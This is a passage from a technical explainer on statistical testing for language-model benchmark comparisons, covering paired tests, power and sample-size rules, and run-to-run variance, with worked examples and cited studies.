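The uncorrected formula did well overall, despite being so far off for a 4–0 split, because the error rates are averages over every number of discordant items that might have turned up. If two equally good models disagree on exactly four items, the formula gives a significant result one time in eight. If they disagree on six or seven, it does so only 3% or 2% of the time, which brings the average down. That average is relevant when choosing a test in advance, but it is less helpful to a researcher who already knows that two models disagreed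 on four items. The exact p-value is safer to report in that case.

The smallest lead that can be significant is six items with the exact test, five with mid-p and four with the uncorrected formula. A two-item lead has a p-value well above 0.05 with all three, so the choice among them matters only for larger leads.

### One-sided tests

A one-sided test counts only splits that favour A, which halves the exact p-value when A is ahead. The 5–3 split then has a p-value of 0.36, and a 5–0 split becomes significant, with a p-value of 0.031.

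A one-sided test is legitimate only if the researcher decided before seeing the results that a lead for B would not count as a finding. Someone who waits to see which model is ahead and then tests in that direction at a threshold of 0.05 is running a two-sided test with a threshold of 0.10.

Even the most lenient combination, a one-sided test with the uncorrected formula, gives a 2–0 split a p-value of 0.079.

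### The paired standard error

A p-value doesn't show how large the difference between the models might be. For that we need an interval. Give each item a score of +1 if only A is right, −1 if only B is right, and 0 otherwise. The average of these scores is A's lead as a share of the items, here 2/50 or 4 points. Miller calculates its standard error with the same formula he uses for partial-credit scores. For right-or-wrong items this simplifies to

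paired standard error = √( (b + c − (b − c)²/n) / (n(n − 1)) )

With b = 5, c = 3 and n = 50, the standard error is √(7.92/2,450) = 0.057, or 5.7 points. The rough 95% interval is 4 ± 1.96 × 5.7, or about −7 to +15 points, so A could be well ahead of B or several points behind over the whole population of questions.

If the two models had answered different questions, their errors would be independent and their variances would add:

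unpaired standard error = √( SE_A² + SE_B² ) = √( 5.4² + 5.9² ) = 8.0 points

The interval would then run from about −12 to +20. Pairing narrows the interval because some questions are hard for both models. A set with many hard questions lowers both scores, and most of that effect disappears when the scores are subtracted. In the example, the correlation between A's and B's answers is about 0.5, so pairing roughly halves the variance of the difference. Kotawala measured correlations of 0.46 to 0.81 between closely matched open models. Miller calls the improvement "free" because it requires no extra questions, only a record of which ones each model got right.

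### Overlapping intervals do not prove a tie

Comparing two models by checking whether their error bars overlap, as readers often do, can hide a real difference. Suppose B had got 33 items right instead of 39, and A had also got all of those 33 right. The discordant items would then split 8–0, for an exact p-value of 0.008. But A's Wilson interval would still be 69.2% to 90.2% and B's would be 52.2% to 77.6%, an overlap of more than eight points.

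Pairing explains part of the discrepancy, since separate intervals ignore that the same questions were hard for both models. But the overlap rule is too strict even for models that answered different questions. If both scores have the same standard error, their normal 95% intervals overlap until the scores are 3.92 standard errors apart. In an unpaired test, the difference is already significant at 2.77, because chance is unlikely to push one score far up and the other far down at the same time.

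### Where paired intervals fail

The normal interval for a difference has the same weakness on small sets as the interval for a single score. If model A wins four items and model B wins none on a 50-item test, the paired standard error is 3.9 points and the 95% interval runs from 0.4 to 15.6 points. This interval excludes zero, although the exact p-value is 0.125. If the models agree on every item, the standard error is zero and the interval has zero width.

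Bowyer and colleagues also simulated paired comparisons, drawing a true accuracy for each model and a usually positive correlation between the models' answers. On small sets, the paired normal and bootstrap intervals contained the true difference much less often than they should have. A Bayesian interval that allowed for the correlation performed far better. They recommend this interval, and consider it reasonable to substitute a simpler Bayesian interval that ignores the pairing.

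All these methods also assume that the items are independent. On WNLI, where items share sentences, a model's six wins might come from only three sentences. The result would then be closer to 3–0, with a p-value of 0.25, than to 6–0. For such cases, Miller gives a clustered version of the paired standard error, which adds up the products of the difference scores within each group of related items.

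Grouping can matter even on a large test. Kotawala grouped the 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, by their 14 subjects. For two neighbouring models on the leaderboard, accounting for the groups multiplied the variance of the difference by 31.5, because one model's lead came largely from a few subjects.

### The paired bootstrap

The bootstrap for a single score resamples one model's answers. The paired version resamples items and keeps both models' answers to each item together:

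1. Draw 50 items from the 50 in the same way as before.
2. Score A and B on this same draw and record the difference.
3. Repeat many times. *Contrastive Decoding for Synthetic Data Generation in Low-Resource Language Modeling* (2025) uses 1,000 draws.
4. Take the middle 95% of the differences. If this range excludes zero, the difference counts as significant.

For the 5–3 split, the range is close to the formula's −7 to +15 points. Drawing a separate set of items for each model in step 2 would undo the pairing and give an interval as wide as the unpaired one.

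The bootstrap overstates the evidence for a difference when the models differ on only a few items and all of them favor the same model. If A wins all of these items, no draw can put B ahead, because the pool contains no item that only B got right. With a 4–0 split on 50 items, only 1.5% of draws miss all four of A's wins and give a difference of zero. The middle 95% of the drawn differences therefore lies entirely above zero, and the result counts as significant despite an exact p-value of 0.125.

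### The permutation test

If A and B are equally good, the labels "A" and "B" on their answers to an item are interchangeable. The sign-flip permutation test, which is also part of Chandrahas's software, uses this idea:

1. Compute the average difference between the models.
2. For each item, keep or reverse the sign of the difference at random, which amounts to swapping the two models' answers. Compute the new average.
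3. Repeat P times and count how many averages are at least as far from zero as the original.
4. The p-value is (1 + that count) / (1 + P).

Reversing the sign of a zero difference changes nothing, so on right-or-wrong items only the discordant ones matter, and each of their signs is equally likely to be positive or negative. Eight discordant items have 256 possible patterns of signs, and 186 of them give either model a lead of two or more. The p-value is therefore 186/256, the same 0.73 as before. Kotawala notes that the permutation test and the exact McNemar test are the same for right-or-wrong items. The permutation test is mainly useful for benchmarks that give partial credit, where there is no simple count of wins.

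*When +1% Is Not Enough* (2025) applies a sign-flip permutation test to the differences between paired runs with different seeds, not to single items. It recommends claiming an improvement only if the bootstrap interval is entirely above zero and the permutation p-value is below 0.05. Applied to items, this rule would block a claim based on a 4–0 split, which passes the bootstrap but not the permutation test.

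### A large p-value does not show equality

A p-value of 0.73 means that two equally able models could easily have produced A's lead, but so could models that differ in ability. The interval of −7 to +15 points includes a true lead of 10 points for A, which would matter to almost anyone choosing between the models. If the eight disagreements on these 50 items had split 4–4, the p-value would be 1, but the interval would still run from −11 to +11 points. Showing that two models are practically equal requires the whole interval to fit within a margin too small to matter, and 50 items with eight disagreements can't produce an interval that narrow.

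The lead is still weak evidence in A's favour. Bowyer and colleagues point out that Bayesian methods can give the probability that one model is better than the other. If we assume beforehand that A's long-run share of the discordant items is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%, then after a 5–3 split there is a 75% probability that its share is above half, which would make A the better model. Someone who had to choose on this evidence alone should choose A, with a one-in-four chance that B is better.

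Attia and colleagues found that most of their training runs made no significant difference on tests of 150 to 198 items. They interpret this as a limit on what the available Arabic tests can show, not as evidence that the training had no effect.

### PolyRoute's unresolved top five

In *PolyRoute*, Khan and Kumar (2026) calculated how large the accuracy gap between two systems must be for their benchmark to distinguish them. The benchmark has 322 customer-support messages in twelve languages, and a system must send each one to billing, technical support or a third department for everything else. Each message accounts for 0.31 percentage points of accuracy.

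The five best fine-tuned systems score between 93.8% and 96.6%. On average, two of them disagree on 3.6% of the items, or about twelve messages. Khan and Kumar estimate the smallest gap the test can resolve as

3.42 × √( d / n )

where d is the share of discordant items and n the number of items. The factor 3.42 is for a significance threshold of 1% and a power of 80%, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of that size. With d = 0.036 and n = 322, the answer is 3.6 points, again about twelve items. One system would have to win practically every item on which the two disagreed. The largest actual gap among the five is 2.8 points, or nine items, so the benchmark cannot reliably rank them.

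Some published differences between models are only a few items. A language model with no training on the task got 313 messages right, and the best fine-tuned system got 311. The exact p-value for this two-item lead was 0.80, which corresponds to a 9–7 split among the messages that only one of the two systems got right. The best fine-tuned system led another version, trained on half as many additional examples, by six items, with a p-value of 0.11, which corresponds to an 8–2 split.

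Training the same system again changes some of its answers. Khan and Kumar trained their best system three times with different seeds, and any two versions disagreed on 2.7% of the items. That is three-quarters of the disagreement they found between different systems in the top five.

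## How many items it takes to detect a real gain

Suppose A is four points better than B over the whole population of questions, and the two models disagree on 16% of questions, as they did on the 50 in the example. If many teams each drew 50 questions and ran the exact McNemar test, only about one team in twenty would find a significant lead for A.

That one-in-twenty chance is the test's power, the probability that it detects a real difference of a given size. Researchers conventionally aim for 80%. The minimum detectable difference is the smallest real difference that a test detects with the chosen power.

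### The sample-size rule

Let d be the share of discordant items in the population and Δ (delta) the true gain. With the +1, −1 or 0 scoring used for the paired standard error, the squared score is 1 on discordant items and 0 on all others. Its average is d, so the variance of the score is d − Δ². When two models are close, Δ² is much smaller than d (0.0016 against 0.16 here), so we can drop it. The standard error of the gain on n items is then about √(d/n).

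For a result to be significant at the 5% level, the observed gain must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. Observed gains scatter around the true gain in a roughly normal curve, and 80% of a normal curve lies above the point 0.84 standard errors below its centre. The true gain must therefore be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors for 80% of the observed gains to be significant:

Δ = 2.80 × √( d / n )

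Squaring both sides and rearranging gives the number of items:

n = 7.85 × d / Δ²

With d = 0.16, detecting a true 4-point gain takes 7.85 × 0.16 / 0.04² = 785 items, and halving the gain quadruples the number needed. With 785 items, the models would disagree on about 126, A's lead would average 31 items, and a lead of about 22 would be significant. With 50 items, the minimum detectable difference is 2.80 × √(0.16/50), or about 16 points.

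The table gives the minimum detectable difference in percentage points, for 80% power at the 5% level.

| Items | 5% discordant | 10% | 16% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | – | – | 15.8 | 17.7 |
| 100 | – | 8.9 | 11.2 | 12.5 |
| 200 | 4.4 | 6.3 | 7.9 | 8.9 |
| 500 | 2.8 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 5.6 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| 10,000 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.3 |

(A dash means that no possible gain is large enough.)

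The share of discordant items matters as much as the number of items, and researchers often don't record it. Zhuang, Li and Fan (2026), in *Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect*, apply the same rule to quantization, which saves memory by storing a model's internal numbers less precisely. They tested four models before and after quantization on 500 items from each of four benchmarks. The largest of the 16 changes in accuracy was a loss of 3.2 points. That exceeds the minimum detectable difference if the two versions disagree on 5% of items, but not if they disagree on 10%. The team could not tell which case applied because it had not kept the item-by-item results. The other 15 changes were too small to detect reliably in either case. Zhuang and colleagues recommend describing such changes as indistinguishable at this sample size, because calling them "small" implies that someone has measured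 them.

### Miller's formula

Miller gives a more general version that also covers partial credit and models whose answers vary from run to run:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × ( ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B ) / Δ²

Here ω² is the variance across questions of the difference between the two models' expected scores. Each σ² term is the variance of one model's score over repeated answers to the same question, and K is the number of answers each model gives per question. When answers are scored right or wrong and each model answers each question once, the bracket equals d − Δ², so the formula is practically the same as the simpler rule.

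In his worked example each model's score on a question never varies, ω² is 1/9, and the aim is to detect a 3-point gain:

n = 7.85 × (1/9) / 0.03² ≈ 969

Miller concludes that new benchmarks should contain at least 1,000 questions. (He derives 1/9 from scores spread evenly between 0 and 1 with a correlation of 0.5. Those conditions actually give 1/12, and about 727 questions. But 1/9 is still a realistic figure, since it corresponds to two models that disagree on about 11% of right-or-wrong items.)

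He also works out a case with 198 questions, the size of GPQA Diamond. If the models' answers vary a lot from run to run, the minimum detectable difference is 13.2 points with one answer per question and 7.5 points with ten.

### Where the rule breaks down

A model's gain can't exceed the share of discordant items, so if 5% of items are discordant, one model can be at most five points better than the other. The rule doesn't account for this limit, and for 50 items with 5% discordant it gives an impossible gain of 8.9 points. It gives impossible gains whenever the expected number of discordant items, n × d, is below 7.85. A test with so few discordant items can't reach 80% power, even if one model is right on every discordant item.

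The invented example is barely above the limit, with eight discordant items expected. The largest gain it allows is 16 points, which occurs when B never wins an item. The gain is then significant on the exact test if at least six items are discordant, which has a probability of 83%. If B wins a few items, the power drops below 80%.

The rule also uses a normal approximation, and the exact test is stricter. Kotawala simulated comparisons on 500 items that should have had 80% power by the normal formula. Typical power was 79% with the uncorrected or mid-p test and 76% with the exact test, which fell ten points short in the worst case. When there are few discordant items, calculating the power of the exact or mid-p test directly is safer.

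The rule works well on larger samples. Kotawala took three real pairs of models whose scores were 6 to 10 points apart, calculated how many items each comparison needed, and drew 1,000 random samples of that size for each pair. Between 80% and 83% of the samples gave a significant difference.

When items are related, a calculation that treats them as independent can greatly underestimate how many are needed. For the two models compared on MMLU-Pro where one's lead came largely from a few subjects, detecting a gap of 6.6 points would take 432 items if they were independent. Kotawala's estimate rises to 13,621 after allowing for the grouping by subject, which is more items than the benchmark contains.

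### Estimating power by simulation

Card and colleagues recommend a simulation, which works with any statistical test and doesn't need the normal curve:

1. Choose the test, the significance threshold and the number of items.
2. Assume a true gain and a share of items on which the models agree. These fix the chance that only the new model is right, (d + Δ)/2, and the chance that only the old one is, (d − Δ)/2.
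3. Draw a simulated set of n items with those chances, and record the observed gain and its p-value.
4. Repeat thousands of times.
5. The power is the share of simulated sets in which the gain is significant and favours the model assumed to be better.

In their example, the test has 500 items and the new model is two points better. The models agree on 90% of items, so the new model alone is right on 6% and the old one alone on 4%. The estimated power is only about 25%. It would be nearly 80% with 2,000 items, or with 500 items if the gain were four points or the models agreed on 97.5% of items. The sample-size rule gives almost the same item counts, with 1,963 in the first case and 491 in the other two.

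The hard part is choosing the gain and the share of agreement beforehand. Card and colleagues suggest using results on validation data if both models have them. Among 144 models submitted to SQuAD 2.0, a reading test, agreement between models on the validation set predicted agreement on the test set almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.99. Another option is to look at past results. They fitted a line to ten strong models on GLUE's two- and three-way classification tasks:

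agreement = 0.414 + 0.582 × (lower accuracy) − 0.466 × (gain)

For two models with accuracies of 78% and 82%, this predicts agreement on 85% of items. The other 15% would be discordant, close to the 16% in the invented example.

The power calculation should use a gain that would matter or that earlier work makes plausible. Zhu, Mak and colleagues (2020), in *NLPStatTest*, point out that almost any difference, however trivial, becomes significant on a large enough test. Their software can estimate power by resampling the results already collected. Card and colleagues advise against calculating power from the observed gain, because the result only restates the p-value. For A's two-item lead, such a calculation would give very low power, which adds nothing to the p-value of 0.73.

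### What the GLUE test sets could detect

In 2020 Card and colleagues estimated the minimum detectable difference from the best model of the time for each GLUE task scored by accuracy. They compared these estimates with the average gain in papers that claimed a new best result.

| Test set | Items | Average claimed gain (points) | Minimum detectable difference (points) | Best accuracy, May 2020 |
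|---|---|---|---|---|
| WNLI | 147 | 1.72 | 5.26 | 94.5% |
| MRPC | 1,725 | 0.63 | 1.62 | 92.0% |
| SST-2 | 1,821 | 0.57 | 1.02 | 97.2% |
| QQP | 390,965 | 0.36 | 0.11 | 91.0% |

The task in MRPC is to decide whether two sentences mean the same thing. In SST-2, it is to decide whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative, and in QQP, whether two questions from Quora are duplicates.

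On WNLI, the minimum detectable difference is nearly eight items, and the best model got only about eight wrong. A new model would have had to correct nearly all of them for the test to detect the improvement reliably. The average claimed gain was a third of that minimum. MRPC and SST-2 have more than ten times as many items as WNLI, but their claimed gains were also well below what the tests could detect. On QQP, the average claimed gain was three times the minimum.

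Most of the papers had not run a significance test on the test set. Card and colleagues estimated that 46% of the 57 claimed improvements came from comparisons with adequate power, and that about 51% would have been significant. These figures are rough because the team had to predict how often the models agreed. They suggested that researchers enlarge MRPC and SST-2 or stop using them to compare models.

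Leading models have since stopped competing on GLUE. Its creators released a harder successor, SuperGLUE, in 2019, after models had passed the human baseline on GLUE. Models passed the human baseline on SuperGLUE less than two years later.

Small gains are still common on newer benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified has 500 software engineering tasks. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) found that the benchmark's top score rose 13 times in 2025, by a median of 0.8 points, or four tasks. A four-task lead can't be significant on the exact test. Detecting a true gain of 0.8 points would take more than 6,000 tasks, even if the two models disagreed on only 5% of them.

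Even large benchmarks can't reliably detect every gap between models. Kotawala made 40 pairwise comparisons of five open models on four benchmarks, each with more than a thousand items. Eleven comparisons lacked 80% power to detect a gap of the size observed, including all seven in which the models were within two points of each other. All 23 comparisons with a gap above five points had that much power. On MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 items, four of the nine gaps between adjacent models in the top ten were too small to detect reliably.

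### Small subsets of large benchmarks

Running every item of a large benchmark is slow and expensive, so some researchers test models on a small subset, called a micro-benchmark. Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025), in *How Reliable Is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, checked how often these subsets rank two models in the same order as the full benchmark.

They used existing results for 366 models on MMLU and 470 on MMLU-Pro, GPQA and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. In each of 50 trials they randomly divided the models into two sets. They used the first set's answers to choose subsets of 10 to 1,000 items, and the second set to check the rankings. They compared four selection methods with two kinds of random sampling. One method, Anchor Points, groups items on which the first set of models behaved alike and takes one item from each group.

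Yauney and colleagues sorted pairs of models by the gap between them on the full benchmark. They then found the smallest gap at which a subset ranked the better model higher at least 80% of the time.

No method could reliably rank models 3.5 points apart on MMLU-Pro with 10 items. For models two points apart, no 10-item subset ranked them correctly more than 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Random sampling did much worse than the best methods with 10 items. On MMLU, ten random items reliably ranked only models about 20 points apart.

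Ranking two models with similar accuracy often required around 250 items. With that many items, every selection method could reliably rank models about two points apart, and simple random sampling did about as well as the others. Careful item selection therefore helps most on subsets that are too small to separate close models with any method.

Models of similar size tend to have similar scores, which makes them harder to rank. Yauney and colleagues looked at 32 models with eight billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), most of which scored between 27% and 40% on MMLU-Pro. With 25 items, every method needed a gap of at least five points to reproduce the full benchmark's ranking of two models reliably, but 51% of the pairs were no more than five points apart. With 1,000 items, 21% of the pairs were still unlikely to be ranked reliably.

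These numbers look better than those from the sample-size rule because the standard is lower. A test puts the better model first 80% of the time when the true gap is 0.84 standard errors. An 80% chance of a significant result requires a gap of 2.80 standard errors, and so about eleven times as many items. If A is truly four points better than B and they disagree on 16% of questions, about 71 items would put A ahead 80% of the time, ignoring ties. That may be enough for someone who has to choose one of the two models and loses little by choosing wrongly, but a published claim that A is better needs the 785 items given by the sample-size rule.

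### Why significant gains on small tests are too large

A small test set usually fails to detect a small gain. When the result is significant, the observed gain is far larger than the true one.

If one model is right and the other wrong on 10% of the items in a 150-item test, the standard error of the difference in their accuracy is √(0.10/150), or 2.6 points, so only an observed lead above about 5 points is significant. On the exact test, those 15 items would have to split at least 12–3, a lead of 6 points. A model that is truly one point better can therefore reach significance only if its observed lead is at least five times its true lead.

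Under the normal approximation, the better model gets a significant lead in about 6% of samples, and the worse model gets one in another 1%. About one significant result in seven therefore favors the worse model. The average significant lead is about six points.

In *Beyond Power Calculations*, Gelman and Carlin (2014) call a significant result in the wrong direction a Type S (sign) error and an overestimate of the size a Type M (magnitude) error. Card and colleagues measure both in their simulation. Among the significant results, they count the share with the wrong sign and average the ratio of the observed gain to the true one. In their example with 500 items and a true gain of two points, significant gains average nearly four points, 1.9 times the true gain. With 2,000 items, the ratio falls to 1.1.

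Gelman and Carlin recommend doing these calculations after a study as well as before it. Unlike power calculated from the observed gain, they use an assumed true gain from outside the study. A researcher who sees a significant 6-point lead on 150 items could check how much similar changes to a model have improved accuracy on larger tests. If the improvement was one or two points, most of the 6-point lead is probably luck.

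*Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* argues that these measures do not help researchers design or interpret studies. It proposes testing whether an effect exceeds a chosen minimum instead of whether it differs from zero. On the 150-item test, showing a gain of more than one point would require an observed lead of about six points. This is a sensible way to plan a comparison, and it guards against claims based on trivial gains. But it requires a larger lead for significance, so when power is low, the leads that pass will still tend to be larger than the true gain. The exaggeration factor gives a rough idea of how much to discount them, but its accuracy depends on the guess about the true gain.

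### Large gains on small tests

Small tests can still detect large gains. If one model is truly 20 points better than another and they disagree on 24% of questions, the rule gives 7.85 × 0.24 / 0.20² = 47 items. A 50-item benchmark is therefore enough to show that a new model is far ahead of an old one, and expensive expert-written questions may be worth using for that purpose alone.

But gains of that size are impossible once scores are high. A model that already scores 95% can improve by at most five percentage points, which is seven or eight items on a 150-item test.

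A significant result on a small test also doesn't show that the true gain is large. Suppose researchers try 100 changes to a model on the 150-item test, with 10% of items discordant each time. Ten of the changes bring a true gain of eight points, and the other 90 bring one point. The test would detect about nine of the ten large gains and about five of the 90 small ones, and those five would show an average lead of about six points. More than a third of the significant results would then come from one-point gains, with scores much like those of the eight-point gains.

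## Variation from repeated runs, hardware and wrong answer keys

If model A answers the same 50 items again, it may get 39 or 43 right instead of 41. Its two-item lead over B may depend on which run the developer reported.

### Why the same model gives different answers

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks unlikely tokens. At temperature 0 it always picks the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding. One different token early in an answer can lead to different reasoning and a different result.

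Answers can change even at temperature 0. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Companies that run language models process requests in batches, and the size of a batch can change the order of the additions. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) gives the example of a recipe that calls for "sugar, flour, and". If "eggs" and "butter" are almost equally probable, rounding determines which one comes next. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) attributes such changes to batch size when a model runs on a single GPU.

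*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) tested greedy decoding on 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. With numbers stored in the common 16-bit format BF16, which keeps two or three significant digits, the accuracy of one seven-billion-parameter model on AIME 2024 had a standard deviation of up to 9 points across the setups. With the 32-bit format FP32, which keeps about seven digits but takes twice the memory, the variation almost disappeared.

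### Item-sampling and run-to-run variance

Let pᵢ be the chance that A gets item i right on any one run, and p the average of these chances over the population of questions. The variance of a single answer is p(1 − p), as before, and it splits into two parts:

p(1 − p) = (variance of pᵢ across items) + (average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ))

The variance in model A's score has two parts. Item-sampling variance arises because some questions are easier for A than others, and run-to-run variance arises because A can get the same question right on one run and wrong on another.

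Suppose A always gets 35 of the 50 items right, always gets 3 wrong, and has an even chance on the other 12. Its expected score is 35 + 6 = 41. Only the 12 uncertain items change between runs, and the number A gets right among them has a standard deviation of √(12 × 0.25) = 1.7 items, or 3.5 points. If the population has the same mix of questions, the standard error from sampling items is 4.2 points. Together they give √(3.5² + 4.2²) = 5.4 points, the standard error calculated earlier from A's score alone. That figure therefore includes both kinds of variation, but we can't determine from a single run how much comes from each.

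Suppose B also has 12 uncertain items and an expected score of 39. If both models answered the same 50 items again, B would finish ahead about 15% of the time and the two would tie about 12% of the time.

### Averaging several answers per item

A developer can have the model answer each item K times and use the average as the item's score. The standard error is then

standard error = √( (item-sampling variance + run-to-run variance / K) / n )

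Only the run-to-run part shrinks as K grows. In Miller's example, the chances pᵢ are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The item-sampling variance is then 1/12 and the run-to-run variance is 1/6, so the total variance with K answers is (1 + 2/K)/3 times the variance with one answer.

| Answers per item | Variance compared with one answer | Standard error on 50 items (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7.1 |
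| 2 | 2/3 | 5.8 |
| 4 | 1/2 | 5.0 |
| 6 | 4/9 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 2/5 | 4.5 |
| Unlimited | 1/3 | 4.1 |

The variance falls by a third with two answers and by half with four, but never by more than two-thirds. Most of the benefit comes from the first few repeats. (On tests where the answer is a single token, its probability gives the same result as unlimited repeats.)

### Repeated answers are not new items

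When a model answers each of 50 items four times, the four answers to an item form a cluster, because a question that is hard for the model on the first try is still hard on the fourth. The correct standard error in Miller's case is 5.0 points. The ordinary formula with n = 200, which treats all the answers as independent, would give 3.5 points.

In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) had 16 models attempt each of 99 recent LeetCode programming problems five times, at a temperature of 0.3. For the typical model, an interval that treated the 495 answers as independent was about half as wide as it should have been for a claim about new problems, and about twice as wide as it should have been for a claim about those 99 problems alone, where only run-to-run variation matters.

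On average, a model got all five answers right or all five wrong on 80% of problems. Even unlimited repeats would therefore have narrowed the interval for a model's score by only 14% for the typical model and 23% for the most variable one. Zhou and colleagues recommend using two or three runs to measure run-to-run variation and spending the rest of the budget on new problems. More repeats make sense when new problems are very expensive to produce. On their figures, five runs per problem is best if writing and checking a problem costs about 73 times as much as generating one answer.

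The share of items whose result changes between runs varies from test to test. *HEPToolBench 1.2* (2026), a test of how well models operate particle physics software, ran ten models five times on 28 tasks. In 82.5% of the model-task pairs, the model either passed every time or failed every time. *AgentLens* (2026), which tests coding agents, ran one model five times on 32 test cases, and 16 of them passed on some runs and failed on others. The team deliberately chose a mid-range model because a model that can only just do the tasks shows the most variation.

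### Why a lower temperature is no cure

Miller advises against setting the temperature to 0 to remove run-to-run variation. In his first example, the model's chance of being right is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across a set of true-or-false questions. At temperature 0 the model always gives its more probable answer, so every chance above a half becomes 1 and every chance below a half becomes 0. The run-to-run variance falls from 1/6 to zero, but the item-sampling variance rises from 1/12 to 1/4. The total variance stays at 1/4, and averaging over repeated runs can no longer reduce any of it.

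Sida Wang found the same pattern on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about computer code. Run-to-run variation was larger than item-sampling variation at temperature 0.8 and smaller at 0.2, but the total hardly changed.

A lower temperature can also change the score itself. In Miller's second example, where the chances of a correct answer are spread evenly between one-third and 1, expected accuracy rises from 67% to 75% when the temperature drops to 0. Accuracy can also fall. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) tested agents (models plus the software that lets them edit files and run commands) on SWE-bench Verified, with ten attempts at all 500 tasks in each setup. One agent solved 31.4% of tasks at temperature 1.0 and 20.4% at temperature 0. Its scores varied just as much at 0, with a standard deviation of one percentage point at both temperatures.

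### Pairing and averaging together

Averaging repeated runs helps more when comparing two models. Pairing already cancels much of the variation from differences in question difficulty, so run-to-run variation makes up a larger share of what remains.

Sida Wang measured this with what he calls the all-pairs method. He takes the item-by-item results of many models on a benchmark, subtracts the scores of every pair of models on each item, and calculates the variance of the difference. Where the models have answered each item several times, he also splits that variance into its item-sampling and run-to-run parts. For pairs of models with similar accuracy, he found a simple pattern across benchmarks:

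standard error of (A − B) ≈ standard error of A

The invented example fits this rule well, with 5.7 points for the difference and 5.4 for A alone. Without pairing, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.4 times that of one score.

He explains the rule with a model in which A and B have the same chance u of getting a given question right, and answer independently once the question is fixed. The variance of the difference on that question is then 2u(1 − u). If the values of u follow a particular U-shaped curve, with many questions that the models almost always get right or almost always get wrong, this variance averages p(1 − p) across questions, the same as the variance of a single score. The curve fitted the real results well. The main exception was multiple-choice tests on which models scored little better than guessing.

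He calculated how large a lead on HumanEval's 164 problems must be to give a p-value below 0.05 when the models score around 50%.

| Method | Standard error of the difference (points) | Lead needed (points) | Lead needed (items) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per item | 6 | 12 | about 20 |
| Unpaired, averaged | 4 | 8 | about 13 |
| Paired, one answer per item | 4 | 8 | about 13 |
| Paired, averaged | 1–2 | 2–4 | 3 to 7 |

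Pairing and averaging together can make a lead of a few items significant on a small benchmark. But the last row assumes that run-to-run variation contributes more to the error in the difference than item sampling does. Sida Wang found that this is usually true at temperatures between 0.7 and 1. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems with about a thousand answers per problem, the standard error of a difference from run-to-run variation was typically more than twice that from item sampling. The gain is largest when comparing two versions of the same model. When Wang compared two training runs that started from the same point on SWE-bench Verified, the run-to-run part was about six times the item-sampling part.

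Pairing and repeated answers help less when models answer consistently or differ in what they are good at. Zhou and colleagues used pairing and five answers per item, but their models ran at a low temperature and most problems had the same outcome every time. They could not separate 12 of the 15 pairs of adjacent models in their ranking at the 95% level.

Collecting more answers to the same questions doesn't change the part of the difference that comes from which questions were sampled. If model A is better at geometry and model B at algebra, their gap depends on how many geometry questions the test contains.

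Averaging over repeated answers also makes very small differences significant. Suppose model A has a 60% chance of answering each question correctly and model B has 61%. On 100 questions with one answer each, the standard error of the difference is 7 points, too large to tell the models apart. With enough answers per question, the one-point gap becomes statistically significant, but it may not matter in practice. In Sida Wang's example, the questions are true or false, so both models score 100% if each answers many times and submits its most common answer.

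### Twenty runs on 30 and 40 questions

Run-to-run variation has undermined published claims most in competition mathematics. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) ran nine open models of 1.5 or 7 billion parameters 20 times each with different seeds. The tests included AIME 2024, with 30 questions, and AMC 2023, with 40 questions from an easier contest.

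Hochlehnert and colleagues describe the standard deviation across seeds as "ranging from 5 to 15 percentage points". The upper figure can't be right for independent runs. An item adds the most run-to-run variance when the model has an even chance of getting it right, so the standard deviation of a score on n items is at most √(0.25/n), which is 9.1 points for 30 items and 7.9 for 40. An estimate from a few runs can slightly exceed this limit by chance, but 15 is too far above it. Hochlehnert and colleagues' own table of ten-run results has no standard deviation above 8.9 on AIME. The 15 points are probably the gap between a high run and a low one. In their review of training methods, *One Symptom, Three Levers*, Robert and Qader (2026) also read the figure as the spread between two seeds.

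In *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report*, Abdin, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) ran several models 50 times on the 30 questions of AIME 2025 and found standard deviations of about 4 to 6 points. In their smoothed plot, the scores of one 70-billion-parameter model range from 30% to 70%. They add that two averages of five runs each could differ by 5 to 10 points for the same model.

Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten runs on tests this small. If a model's scores have a standard deviation of 5 points across runs, the average of ten runs has a run-to-run error of 5/√10, or 1.6 points. Ten runs reduce the error much less when the score is used to estimate accuracy on other competition questions. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, one of the models they tested, averaged 28.7% on AIME 2024 with a standard deviation of 4.8 points. Those figures imply a standard error for the wider population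 of questions of about 8.3 points with one run and 6.9 with ten.

### Claimed gains that shrank

Hochlehnert and colleagues then retested models whose developers had reported large gains from reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many problems and is rewarded for correct answers. They used the same software and hardware for every model and averaged ten runs. The table gives average accuracy, with the change from the starting model in brackets.

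| Model | Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Starting model | 28.7% | 22.3% |
| Open-RS1 | Reinforcement | 28.9% (+0.2) | 21.3% (−1.0) |
| Open-RS3 | Reinforcement | 29.7% (+1.0) | 24.7% (+2.4) |
| FastCuRL | Reinforcement | 36.3% (+7.6) | 27.0% (+4.7) |
| DeepScaleR | Reinforcement | 37.0% (+8.3) | 30.3% (+8.0) |
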